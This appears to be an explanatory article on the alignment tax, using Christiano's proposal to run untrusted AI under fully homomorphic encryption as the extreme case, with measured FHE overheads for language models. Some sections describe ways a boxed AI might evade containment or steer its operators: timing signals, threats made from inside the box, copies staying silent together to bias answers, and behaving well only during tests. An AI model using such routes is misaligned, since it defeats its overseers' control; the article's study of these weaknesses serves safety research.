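# The alignment tax of cryptographic containment: how the cost of a safety measure affects whether AI developers adopt it

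## What is an alignment tax?

An alignment tax is the extra cost of building or running an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a safety measure, compared with an otherwise similar system without it. Researchers call an AI system "aligned" when it tries to do what the people who build and use it want. The *Alignment Tax* entry on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk, warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because the cost may be developers' time, extra computing or a less capable system as well as money. Some writers prefer "safety tax".

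The size of the tax matters because competing AI developers usually decide for themselves which safety measures to adopt, and a measure protects nobody if they all leave it out. Developers can adopt a measure with a low tax without much argument, but they need a further reason to adopt one with a high tax, such as a law, an agreement among rivals or their own fear of an accident.

### Where the term comes from

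The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about development time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made the claim in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), published on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. He argued that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) takes extra code and testing and rules out some of the fastest methods. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One takes every shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. He proposed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes two years, the careful one takes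 at least three, and if the reckless project takes ten, the careful one takes at least twelve.

Most of his supporting examples came from other kinds of engineering. NASA wrote nearly bug-free code for some projects at about a hundred times the usual cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. He added that alignment could even be easy in theory and still take 50% longer in practice, since new software that has to work the first time usually takes that much longer. These comparisons make a delay of that size plausible but don't measure it, because no one had built an aligned AGI.

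The phrase "alignment tax" spread after the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave a talk, "Current work in AI alignment", at the effective altruism conference EA Global in San Francisco in August 2019. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, this is the first attested use, and Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. He described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, and defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The organisers published a text of the talk in April 2020, and a contributor to the effective altruism movement's EA Forum later described it as the usual reference for the term.

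Between 2017 and 2019 the meaning moved from added time to lost ability. The 2019 meaning was also fairly narrow. Christiano posted his slides in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and the researcher Rohin Shah commented that the main diagram divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects on the world. The tax appears only under alignment. Later usage is looser. In 2022, OpenAI researchers wrote that they wanted a training method with no alignment tax, because a tax encourages people to use models that are more capable but unaligned. They used the word to mean lower scores on ordinary tasks. Containment fits only the broadest sense, the extra cost of any safety measure, because it leaves an AI's aims as they are and only keeps them from taking effect.

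### From no tax to a prohibitive one

The alignment tax is zero if an aligned system is as capable as its unaligned rival, costs the same and is available at the same time. The tax then gives nobody a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the other extreme, aligning the system destroys all of its usefulness. Alignment is then impossible in practice, and a developer must choose between an unaligned AI and no AI. Contributors to LessWrong expect real systems to fall somewhere between these extremes.

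Some safety work even makes a model more useful. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, pointed out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that most of the company's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model with extra training to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training. For those customers the tax was negative. A single figure rarely describes a system's tax, though, because an instruction-trained model that also refuses some reasonable requests is better for most users and worse for a few.

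Christiano saw two ways to deal with a tax above zero. One is to get developers to accept it. That may mean persuading a single company, or helping a group of companies or governments act together so that no member falls behind the others by being careful. The other is to reduce the tax. Researchers can advance the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align, or take an algorithm that developers already want to use and find an aligned version with a small tax. Both approaches aim to bring the tax below the most a developer will accept. Policy work mostly raises that limit, and technical work mostly lowers the tax. The two can be combined, but persuasion would still have a large gap to close if the tax were a thousand times the limit.

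### Four forms of the cost

An alignment tax can be extra computing. If a safer model makes more mistakes on a single try, a developer might run it twice on every question and keep the better answer, which doubles the computing needed.

An alignment tax can take the form of extra development time. To train the language model GPT-3 into the more aligned InstructGPT, OpenAI had people write example answers, compare the model's answers and check the results. Leike estimated that the whole process took about nine months, or about three once the team could reuse its data and code. During those months, OpenAI could not sell the finished product.

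*Weaker performance.* OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses. DALL·E 2's rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike presented this only as a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

*Lost deployment.* A company finishes a model that could answer customers' questions but, for safety, keeps it in a sealed facility and releases only a few checked results. Confinement doesn't make the model less capable or delay its completion, but the company loses the income from the work the model isn't allowed to do. Unlike a delay, which postpones income, confinement may eliminate it.

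These forms can partly be converted into one another. Leike proposed measuring a loss of performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it, so if a safer model needs T% more computing to match the original, the tax is T%. This turns a vague complaint about quality into a number, but it does not work where more computing does not help. For example, running a model ten times will not produce an image that its safeguards block.

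How much each form matters depends on the kind of competition a developer faces. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates competition on performance, cost and date. In one scenario, the first AI past some threshold improves itself so quickly that its owner takes a decisive lead. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but arrives 100 days late, loses that race. If AI systems instead come to dominate the economy over several decades, the 100 days hardly matter, and running costs and quality decide the outcome. A safety measure that is slow to develop but cheap to run would therefore be viable in the slow contest but not in the fast one. The reverse is true of cheap, quick precautions that weaken the product.

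### One-off and recurring costs

Some of these costs occur once for a given model, such as writing the training software and hiring people to rate answers. Others recur with every use, such as running the model twice on each question, so their total grows with the number of questions.

Suppose a model costs one cent per question to run. One safeguard costs $10 million to develop and nothing afterwards, while another costs nothing to develop but adds 10%, or a tenth of a cent, to the cost of each question. Over a billion questions, the second safeguard costs only $1 million. At ten billion questions the two cost the same, and at a hundred billion the second costs $100 million, ten times as much as the first. A company with many customers therefore has good reason to prefer the large one-time cost.

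Leike made what he called a pretty rough guess that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that effort would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so the percentage falls as models grow. He was much more worried about the costs of each use. Customers who use a model through an API can switch suppliers easily, so he thought even a 10% performance tax might be too much in that market.

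A "one-off" cost can mean two things. A developer may pay once per model, and again for the next one if the old methods stop working on more capable systems, as Leike expected they would. Or researchers may find a method that works at every level of capability, so the world pays for the discovery once. This second kind of cost is easy to underestimate because no single company has it in its budget.

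### The overhead factor

To compare safeguards of very different sizes it helps to use a ratio. The overhead factor, written k, is the cost of a computation with the safety measure divided by its cost without it:

k = cost with the measure ÷ cost without it

If a job costs $2 to run normally and $3 with a safety check, k is 1.5. A k of 1 means the measure adds no cost. A tax of T% corresponds to k = 1 + T/100, so running everything twice, a 100% tax, gives k = 2. Yudkowsky's 50% of added time is a k of 1.5, measured in time instead of money.

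An alignment tax should include only the extra work, which takes some care to count. Leike gave the example of a model that needs four attempts instead of one on a tenth of its tasks, and put the tax at 40%. By the rule he used for running everything twice, the tax should be 30% (k = 1.3), because one of the four attempts would have happened anyway. His 40% is right if the four attempts come after a first one that failed. The difference between 30% and 40% hardly matters to a developer. Counting the original work as extra is also harmless when the tax is very large. A 1,000% tax is a k of 11, and few decisions depend on whether the true figure is 10 or 11.

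The size of the job that k multiplies matters more. The same k can be trivial for a small, one-time task and prohibitive when it applies to everything a company sells. Leike supposed that, without any tax, the computing for AI systems that do alignment research would cost 1% as much as developing the next AI model. With a 1,000% tax it would cost 11% as much, a large sum but one that a developer could afford. He concluded that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for such work, although a 10% tax might ruin a commercial product.

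A single ratio also omits income lost because a system never reaches customers. And k times as much computing takes k times as long only if the developer cannot spread the work over more machines.

### The extreme case

Cryptographic containment means running an untrusted AI on encrypted data, so that nothing it computes can be read or take effect before passing an automatic test. Christiano proposed it in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), nine years before his talk on the alignment tax. He described it as a way to quarantine dangerous code "at great expense", but gave no figure. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024), a LessWrong essay named after fully homomorphic encryption, the technique Christiano had in mind, gives its own estimate that k, the slowdown factor, is between 1,000 and 1,000,000. At the low end of this very wide range, an hour of ordinary computing would take about six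 weeks on the same machines, and at the high end it would take 114 years.

Containment is the extreme case because its protection and its burden on developers are both close to the most anyone has proposed. Its guarantee rests on mathematics and doesn't require the AI to be well behaved. The developer faces all four forms of the tax at once: more computing, a later result, a weaker system for any fixed budget, and no product to sell while the AI stays inside. The essay's main objection is the cost of the computing. It adds that lost deployment would deter developers even if that cost fell, since the prospect of deployment is their main motive for building advanced AI. If developers could ever adopt a measure this burdensome, the conditions that made it possible would help explain when they would adopt less burdensome ones.

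Plaintext is data in readable form. Ciphertext is the encrypted version, which looks like noise to anyone without the key. The key is the secret information that converts one into the other. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) illustrates all three with a single bit, a 0 or a 1, as the plaintext. A fair coin toss determines the key, which is 0 for heads and 1 for tails. If the key is 0, the bit stays the same, and if the key is 1, the bit flips. The result is the ciphertext.

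Suppose the secret is 1 and the coin gives a key of 1, so the ciphertext is 0. A stranger who sees the 0 cannot tell whether the secret was 0 with a key of 0 or 1 with a key of 1. Both are equally likely, and no amount of computing can determine which is true. Someone who has the key can apply it again to flip the 0 back to 1. A longer message needs a new coin toss for each bit, so the key is as long as the message.

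Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data before working on it. Christiano's proposal requires encryption that removes this step, so that a machine can run an entire AI as ciphertext while the key is kept elsewhere.

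## How would an AI be run and tested inside encryption?

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows any calculation on encrypted data, and the result stays encrypted until the key holder decrypts it. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that such encryption might be possible, but they could not find a secure way to do it. Craig Gentry found the first one in 2009. He had cloud computing in mind. For example, a hospital could have another company's computers process its patient records without letting that company read them. Christiano's proposal instead aims to protect the computer's owner from a program, so the AI itself is encrypted.

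### Four operations

An FHE scheme has four procedures:

- Key generation produces a secret key, which decrypts, and usually a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt.
- Encryption turns a bit into ciphertext with the help of fresh random numbers.
- Evaluation takes ciphertexts and a description of a calculation, and produces a ciphertext of the result. It does not need the secret key.
- Decryption uses the secret key to turn a ciphertext back into a bit.

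Because the encryption step uses random numbers, the same bit has many possible ciphertexts. Without this randomness, anyone could encrypt a 0 with the public key and compare the result with another ciphertext to learn whether that ciphertext is also an encryption of 0.

A scheme that can add and multiply hidden bits for as long as necessary can evaluate any program, including an AI, because programmers can break every calculation of a fixed length into two operations on bits, XOR and AND (plus the constant 1). XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This is the same as addition if only odd and even matter, since 1 + 1 = 2, which is even and so counts as 0. AND gives 1 when both inputs are 1, which is the same as multiplication.

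The encryption scheme must also be compact, meaning that decrypting the result takes the same amount of work however long the calculation was. Otherwise, a scheme could return the original ciphertexts with a list of instructions, leaving the key holder to decrypt them and do the calculation. That would be useless for containment, because the key holder would be running the AI unencrypted.

### A toy example

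Marten van Dijk, Gentry, Shai Halevi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan devised a version of FHE that needs only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, the sender picks random whole numbers r and q and computes:

c = m + 2r + pq

To decrypt c, the key holder divides it by p, which removes pq and leaves a remainder of m + 2r. Since 2r is always even, the remainder is odd if the bit m is 1 and even if it is 0. Cryptographers call this remainder the noise. It is the distance between the ciphertext and the nearest multiple of p below it.

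Let p be 101. With r = 3 and q = 5, a 1 is encrypted as 1 + 6 + 505 = 512. With r = 2 and q = 7, a 1 is encrypted as 1 + 4 + 707 = 712. The table shows three calculations on these two ciphertexts, with remainders after division by p running from 0 to 100.

| Step | Ciphertext | Noise | Remainder | Decrypts to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 1 | 512 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Encrypt 1 again | 712 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
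| Add (XOR) | 1,224 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply (AND) | 364,544 | 35 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply by 712 again | 259,555,328 | 175 | 74 | 0 | 1 |

Whoever does the adding and multiplying never needs to know that p is 101 or that the hidden bits are 1s. The addition and the first multiplication are correct. The last step fails because the noise has grown to 35 × 5 = 175, which is larger than 101. Dividing by 101 takes away one multiple too many and leaves a remainder of 74, which is even, so the key holder reads 0 instead of 1.

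The scheme needs the noise to protect the key. Without it the two ciphertexts would be 505 and 707, and Euclid's algorithm would find their greatest common divisor, 101, in a few steps. With the noise, someone without the key has only near-multiples of p, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover p from those when the numbers are long enough. A key as short as 101 gives no protection, since anyone could try every odd number. The sizes therefore depend on a security setting, λ: the noise is λ bits long, p is λ² bits and q is λ⁵ bits. Even at λ = 10, which is much too small for real use, that means 10 bits, 100 bits and 100,000 bits. Multiplying two ciphertexts roughly adds the lengths of their noise, so at this setting the product of about ten fresh ciphertexts has noise as long as the key, and decryption fails.

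The same arithmetic gives a public key. The key holder publishes a list of encryptions of 0, and to encrypt a bit, a sender adds a random selection of them to it. In the toy scheme, 307 and 610 are both encryptions of 0, each with a noise of 4. Adding them to 1 gives 918, which leaves an odd remainder, 9, and so decrypts to 1.

### Refreshing a ciphertext

A scheme that breaks down after ten multiplications can't run an AI, which needs very long chains of them. Gentry's solution, bootstrapping, uses the fact that decryption is itself a calculation. The key holder gives the computer an encrypted copy of the secret key. The computer then runs the decryption procedure on the noisy ciphertext and the encrypted key, producing a new ciphertext of the same bit.

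Decryption removes the old noise. Doing it under encryption adds some new noise, but the amount doesn't depend on how noisy the old ciphertext was. If the new noise is low enough to allow at least one more addition or multiplication, the computer can do that operation, refresh the result and repeat without limit. Suppose refreshing could cut the noise of 364,544 in the table from 35 to 9. Multiplying by 712 would then bring the noise to 45, which is below 101 and odd, so the answer would come out as 1.

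The whole-number scheme can't refresh its own ciphertexts in this simple form, because dividing a very long number by p takes more multiplications than the scheme can handle. Van Dijk and his colleagues solved this by publishing a hint about p, a long list of fractions in which a small hidden selection adds up to almost exactly 1/p. With the hint, the computer can do most of the division on the ciphertext beforehand, leaving only a short sum to do under encryption. The scheme's security then depends on a second assumption, that strangers can't find the hidden selection.

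### Christiano's scheme step by step

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano imagined that someone brings him the design of an AI that can improve itself, which he called Hal. Nobody can show that Hal is "friendly", the word people on LessWrong used in 2010 for an AI that would not harm humanity. Hal may, however, be clever enough to design a friendly AI. The scheme is a way of asking for one:

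1. The operator encrypts Hal's code, along with whatever information about the world Hal may need.
2. A computer runs Hal under encryption for a set time.
3. Hal writes the code of a new AI to an output channel. The code comes out as ciphertext, which nobody can read.
4. The operator destroys Hal.
5. The computer runs a verifier, an automatic test of friendliness, on the encrypted code. The verdict is a single encrypted bit, and the operator decrypts only that.
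6. If the verdict is no, the operator does nothing more. If it is yes, the computer runs the new AI, still under encryption, and the operator decrypts only the message that the new AI produces.

Several readers objected that homomorphic encryption hides data, not programs. Christiano replied that a program is also data. The computer runs an unencrypted interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in a programming language, and gives it Hal's encrypted code as input.

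The verifier runs under encryption for a different reason. If it processed Hal's output in plaintext, a carefully written output might exploit a bug in it and take over the machine. Under encryption, the worst Hal's output can do is cause a wrong verdict. If the verdict is no, people outside learn only that one bit.

An operator could also guard against decrypting a message by mistake. Before any decryption, the computer can multiply every bit of the new AI's message by the verdict bit. If the verdict is 0, the decrypted message contains only zeros.

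### Why the AI should have no detectable effect

Ordinary ways of confining a program depend on the designers thinking of every way out, and an AI much cleverer than they are might find one they missed. Christiano used a proof by contradiction to get a guarantee that doesn't depend on anticipating every escape route.

Suppose that running the encrypted Hal has an effect on the outside world that an observer without the key could detect with a feasible amount of computing. The observer could then distinguish Hal from a harmless program of the same length, such as one that only counts, encrypted the same way, by running both and looking for the effect. But an encryption scheme is secure only if nobody without the key can feasibly tell the encryptions of two messages apart. So either the encryption is broken or Hal has no effect that such an observer could detect.

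The proof works because anyone who holds the ciphertext can run the program without any secret information. If running Hal always produced some effect, anyone could use that effect to break the encryption. In the toy scheme, the computer adds 512 to 712 in the same way whether the hidden bits are 0s or 1s, which suggests why such an effect is unlikely.

A reader asked much later whether Hal could signal by pausing or by alternating long and short calculations. Christiano answered that an encrypted program cannot pause. The computer runs a sequence of operations that the operator fixed in advance, and it does the same work whatever Hal is thinking. For the same reason, an encrypted search through a thousand files has to process all thousand, since skipping one would reveal that it didn't matter. This extra work is part of why encrypted computing is slow, but it also stops the AI from sending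 a message through its running time.

The proof requires that Hal not learn the random numbers used in its own encryption. If the operator carelessly included them in the information about the world, Hal could work out what its ciphertext looked like from outside, and the usual definition of secure encryption doesn't cover that case. As long as the random numbers stay secret, Hal can't use the public key alone to find inputs whose ciphertexts would mean something to an onlooker, because it can't predict which ciphertext an input will produce.

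The proof also covers only effects that pass through the computer. One commenter imagined an operator who expects Hal to create humanlike minds inside the box and harm them unless it is let out. The operator may then hesitate to switch the machine off, even though no threat has left the box. A defender of the scheme answered that the danger exists as soon as people know how to write such an AI, whether or not anyone runs it in a box. That seems right as far as it goes, though another commenter thought that a running machine would trouble people more than a design no one had run.

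### Encrypting the whole development process

Christiano's scheme starts with a finished design. Current AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a computer runs a model on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers. If developers encrypt a model only after training it, a dangerous model may already have been running unencrypted for weeks.

The revised *FHE Can't Save Us* describes a version that closes this gap by training the model, aligning it with further training, and evaluating it, all under encryption. The developer sets the safety criteria in advance and decrypts the model only if it meets them. Otherwise, the developer deletes the model and learns only that it failed.

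In Christiano's design, the operator decrypts one message from an AI that has passed the test. In the later design, the developer decrypts the model itself, and can then copy it, sell access to it and connect it to other systems. Encryption gives no protection after that point, so wrongly passing a model would do far more damage.

Full encryption would also hide training from engineers, who normally watch a model's error rate and stop to fix problems. Under this design, each figure they decrypted would be another way for information to get out. Reading one 32-bit score at each of 1,000 points in training would release 32,000 bits, about as much as 4,000 characters of text. If they read nothing, ten failed models would give them ten refusals and no information about what to change.

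The essay also sketches a more ambitious variant, closer to Christiano's original, in which the model must produce an aligned copy of itself before being deleted, and the copy must pass the test. It suggests combining this with "guaranteed safe AI", a research programme in which people write a formal safety specification and a mathematical model of the world, and a checker confirms that an AI meets the specification. The essay finds nothing wrong with the idea in principle, provided the evaluator can judge alignment correctly.

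### Assumptions about mathematics and keys

Christiano wrote that the precaution would let people run dangerous code "in perfect safety", with the main caveat that the automatic screening must leave the code too little room to do harm. His proof has other conditions too, and the most basic is that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any feasible computer to solve. Gentry's scheme relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while the whole-number scheme relies on the near-multiples and hidden-selection problems. If the computer refreshes ciphertexts with a copy of the key encrypted under that same key, as the simplest form of bootstrapping does, the scheme must also stay secure when that copy is public. Cryptographers know of no attack that exploits this in the schemes they use, but they find it difficult to prove that none exists.

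Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. A proof would settle the open question of whether P equals NP, which is roughly whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. If they can, public-key homomorphic encryption cannot be secure. Christiano considered it very likely that they can't, but he was less certain of the further claim that secure homomorphic encryption exists.

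If the assumption turned out to be false, Hal would not automatically be free. The proof shows that a detectable effect would break the encryption, not that broken encryption would produce an effect, and Hal would still have to find a way to act on a machine whose workings it can't see. But operators would lose the guarantee and would again have to hope that they had thought of everything. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) sets out a project to build a box whose safety needs no unproven assumption. Secure multi-party computation, which splits a calculation among several parties, can also do without one, but the parties must be trusted not to pool their pieces.

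The people running the AI must keep the secret key away from it, because the mathematics can't enforce that separation. Someone has to decrypt the verdict, and the machine that does so handles the key in readable form. Christiano accepted that this machine might leak information physically, so it would need its own protection. He also admitted that people are a weak point. An operator with the full key can decrypt a rejected output out of curiosity, and the containment then fails without the AI doing anything clever.

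Christiano proposed destroying the full key and keeping a limited one that could decrypt only approved results. No such key existed at the time, but he expected cryptographers to be able to make one, perhaps using quantum physics. A natural way to build it is to write a program that contains the full key, runs the verifier and decrypts only results that pass, then scramble the program so that nobody can extract the key. Christiano later noted that cryptographers had since made credible proposals for this kind of scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation. He thought it would suit containment better than homomorphic encryption but be even less competitive on cost.

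Software can also contain mistakes. One commenter preferred a simple lock that was easy to check over a cryptographic system that almost nobody would review. Christiano argued that most real-world failures come from the complicated systems around the encryption, and that here the surrounding system is very simple. That is a fair point for the version with one AI and one yes-or-no answer, but it is harder to make for a design that encrypts months of training.

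### The missing verifier

Containment can hold an AI indefinitely, but it is useful only if there is a way to decide when to release a result. Christiano's scheme assumes that researchers have a test that can certify an AI as friendly, an assumption he called optimistic. Nobody had such a test in 2010 or has one now. One defender of the scheme wrote in the comments that the quarantine was sound and that the friendliness test was the weak point.

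Yudkowsky made the main objection in the first comment under *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. He argued that the scheme is useful only if people can build a hostile superintelligence and can prove that a mind it built is friendly, but cannot build a friendly AI directly. He thought this combination very unlikely. The proofs he had in mind would start with a simple AI built by trustworthy people and show that it kept its original purpose each time it rewrote itself. Proving that a finished mind from a hostile source is friendly would take much stronger methods, and he implied that anyone who had them could probably build a friendly AI without the hostile one's help.

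Christiano replied that he, in turn, thought it very unlikely that people would learn to build a friendly AI before they could build a hostile one. He added that both of them might be right, in which case humanity would be in trouble. He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, and a computer can do it mechanically. Hal would have to hand over a new AI with a proof that it is friendly, and the verifier would only have to check each line. On this view, people need a formal language that can express what "friendly" means, and Hal builds the AI and writes the proof.

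He conceded that writing such a definition might be as hard as the original problem, but pointed out that any theory of friendliness would supply a verifier for at least some programs. If Yudkowsky's own theory succeeded, for example, a proof could show that the new AI comes from a known friendly program through changes that each preserve friendliness. The verifier could reject everything else, because rejecting a good AI would only mean having to try again.

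A test that wrongly approved one harmful program in a billion would be excellent for programs picked at random, but a hostile designer would look for exactly the programs that the test gets wrong, and a superintelligence might well find one. The test must therefore never approve a harmful program. Mechanical proof-checking meets that standard for the proof itself, but it cannot show that the definition of "friendly" was the right one. A commenter observed that the difficulty lies in choosing the axioms, which comes before proving the theorems.

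Sixteen years later, the order of discoveries has been closer to what Christiano expected. Companies have built very capable systems, and no one has a formal account of what it would mean for them to be safe. But his reply also needed that account, so Yudkowsky's doubt about verification still stands. Developers today mostly test models by observing their behavior in trial situations. They could run such tests under encryption, but a model that behaves well only during testing would pass.

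### Questions with checkable answers

Christiano also proposed a more modest use for the box that doesn't require a definition of friendliness. The AI would solve problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, and the verifier would release only correct answers. If a problem has exactly one correct answer, the AI can't hide a message in it. For example, if the AI is asked for the smaller prime factor of 8,051, the verifier checks that the answer is a prime factor and the smaller of the two. Only 83 passes, so the AI can only choose whether to give that answer or withhold it.

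Many useful problems have more than one correct answer. Christiano's follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), explains that the AI could choose whichever one served its purposes. A valid proof of a theorem might also contain a coded threat, and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI.

His first remedy was to release only one bit, which tells the operator whether the AI found a valid answer. The box would always report at a fixed moment, such as after exactly ten minutes, so that the timing revealed nothing. A series of such bits can reconstruct a whole answer. Suppose the valid answers are 011, 100 and 101. The operator asks a fresh copy of the AI whether it can find a valid answer beginning with 0, and the box reports yes. He then asks for one beginning with 00 and one beginning with 010, and gets a no each time, which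 leaves only 011. If each AI submits an answer whenever it can, the result is always the first valid answer in numerical order, and none of the AIs can influence which one that is.

This takes up to two questions per bit of the answer. Christiano described a faster method that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion characters long. It adds random extra conditions until only one valid answer remains, then releases the whole answer.

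The scheme depends on the AI answering whenever it can. The AI can cause a false no by staying silent, though it can't cause a false yes, because the verifier reports a yes only after seeing a valid answer. In the example, silence at the first question would lead the operator to 100 instead of 011, so the AI would still have influenced the answer. Christiano proposed that the operator prevent this by rewarding the AI when it produced an answer and punishing it when it did not. The AI would care more about this reward than about anything it could gain by escaping.

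Readers criticized that step. Some argued that the copies might all reason the same way and expect one another to do so. They could then stay silent together without communicating, so that the final answer helped them all. Others doubted that anyone could be sure of an AI's preferences. Christiano first conceded that he could not prove what a rational AI would do. For instance, it might hold back because it suspected it was in a simulation. In a second edit, he wrote, "This scheme doesn't work at all."

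Problems with a single correct answer escape this objection, because an AI that stays silent can withhold the answer but can't change it. These problems are a small part of what anyone would want from a powerful AI, so a box that handles only them would be of little use to a company that sells general-purpose assistants. In the same post, Christiano wrote that he did not think confining an AI was a good idea and would much prefer that nobody came close to needing to. He thought the subject was worth studying because people may not control when a dangerous AI becomes possible. Years later, in the comment about pausing, he wrote that he still considered the cryptography sound but no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting.

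## How much slower is encrypted computation?

Researchers can now run real language models on encrypted data. They usually test with Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Processing a short encrypted prompt with this model takes recent systems roughly 3,000 to 12,000 times as much computing as an ordinary run. These systems encrypt only the user's text and leave the weights readable. Containment must also hide the weights and the training that produces them, so its overhead factor k would be higher.

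### Where the extra work comes from

Most of this research uses CKKS, a form of FHE for approximate arithmetic on decimal numbers, named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. A CKKS ciphertext typically holds 32,768 numbers in positions called slots. Each addition or multiplication is slow, but it acts on every slot at once.

A ciphertext takes up far more space than the numbers inside it. It consists of two lists of 65,536 whole numbers each. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows each whole number to be up to 1,446 bits long, which makes the ciphertext about 24 megabytes at full size. The 32,768 numbers inside it would take up 64 kilobytes as ordinary 16-bit numbers, about 360 times less. The ciphertext shrinks as the calculation proceeds, so the average difference is smaller. The computer also needs 10 to 50 gigabytes of auxiliary keys to process the data without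 decrypting it.

Even unencrypted weights take up much more space, because the computer must convert them to a compatible format before multiplying them with ciphertexts. The usual layout also repeats each weight many times to save computation later. In this form, the weights of Llama-3-8B grow from about 16 gigabytes to 112 terabytes. Jayashankar and colleagues noticed that the repetition leaves a regular pattern, which their software uses to compress the weights to 982 gigabytes without loss.

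Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, slows encrypted computation further. It requires adding numbers from different slots of a list, but CKKS can only combine numbers in the same slot, so the computer has to rotate the list to line them up. Suppose four slots hold 3, 5, 2 and 4. Shifting the list by two places and adding it to the original gives 5, 9, 5, 9. Shifting that by one place and adding again gives the total, 14, in every slot. Each rotation leaves the data encrypted under a different key, and returning them to the original key takes a long calculation called a key switch. In *MOAI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) count rotations among the slowest operations. They rearranged the matrix multiplications of BERT-base, a small language model often used for tests, so that they need 9,648 rotations, while an earlier system needed about 23 times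 as many.

Encrypted computation is slow partly because a CKKS ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row before it must be refreshed, a step called bootstrapping. The settings in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) allow 28 multiplications, of which the refresh itself uses 15, leaving 13 for the AI's own calculation. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 5,890 refreshes to process one short prompt with Llama-3-8B. Bootstrapping's share of the running time depends on the task. In *Cachemir*, it takes 59% of the time needed to generate a single new token (a piece of text about as long as a short word). In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it takes 21% of a typical layer's time when processing a 128-token prompt, because the matrix multiplications are then much larger.

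### Functions that encryption cannot compute directly

CKKS can add, multiply and rotate, but language models also use functions that no fixed number of additions and multiplications computes exactly. One is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. For the scores 2 and 0, softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. An encrypted model has to approximate both the powers of e and the division with polynomials, which use only additions and multiplications.

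A polynomial that approximates such a function well on a narrow range of inputs can be badly wrong outside it. According to *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), the polynomials usually used to approximate comparisons work only on small intervals, such as −1 to 1, and are never accurate around 0. A wider interval needs a polynomial of higher degree (its highest power of the input). Fan and colleagues give a bound on the degree that is sufficient, which grows in proportion to the interval's width. The number of multiplications grows more slowly, roughly as the square root of the degree, so an interval ten times as wide needs about three times as many.

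Fan and colleagues therefore keep the intervals narrow. For softmax, they first divide all the scores by a power of two, so that a short polynomial is enough, and then undo the division by repeated doubling. Squaring each share and dividing by the sum of the squares gives the shares for scores twice as large. For example, the shares for the scores 1 and 0 are 0.73 and 0.27. Their squares are 0.53 and 0.07, and dividing each by the sum of the squares gives 0.88 and 0.12, the correct shares for 2 and 0. Most of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B need two doublings, and the last layer needs five. Each doubling includes another division, which again needs a polynomial.

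These approximations reduce quality only slightly, so nearly all of the tax for the models tested is extra computing. Fan and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, and found that it rose from 12.67 to 12.79 when polynomials replaced the exact functions in an unencrypted run. They give no perplexity for the fully encrypted run, though it produced the expected next token in three repetitions of one test. Jayashankar and colleagues found that BERT-base answered 69.3% of the questions in a standard test correctly both with and without encryption.

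### Measured overheads

Jayashankar and colleagues wrote Cerium, software that spreads encrypted computation over several graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. In their test, Llama-3-8B received an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, and took 43 seconds to produce the first token of its reply on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and 241 seconds on one. The same step without encryption took 0.02 seconds on one B200.

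The fair comparison is one GPU with one GPU, which gives k = 241 ÷ 0.02, or about 12,000. Because the researchers rounded the unencrypted time to a single digit, the true value could be anywhere from about 9,600 to 16,000. On eight GPUs, the encrypted run takes 43 seconds, which is 2,150 times as long as the unencrypted run on one GPU, and it uses 344 GPU-seconds, which is 17,200 times as much GPU time. Using more GPUs shortens the wait but increases total GPU time, because the GPUs spend part of their time exchanging data.

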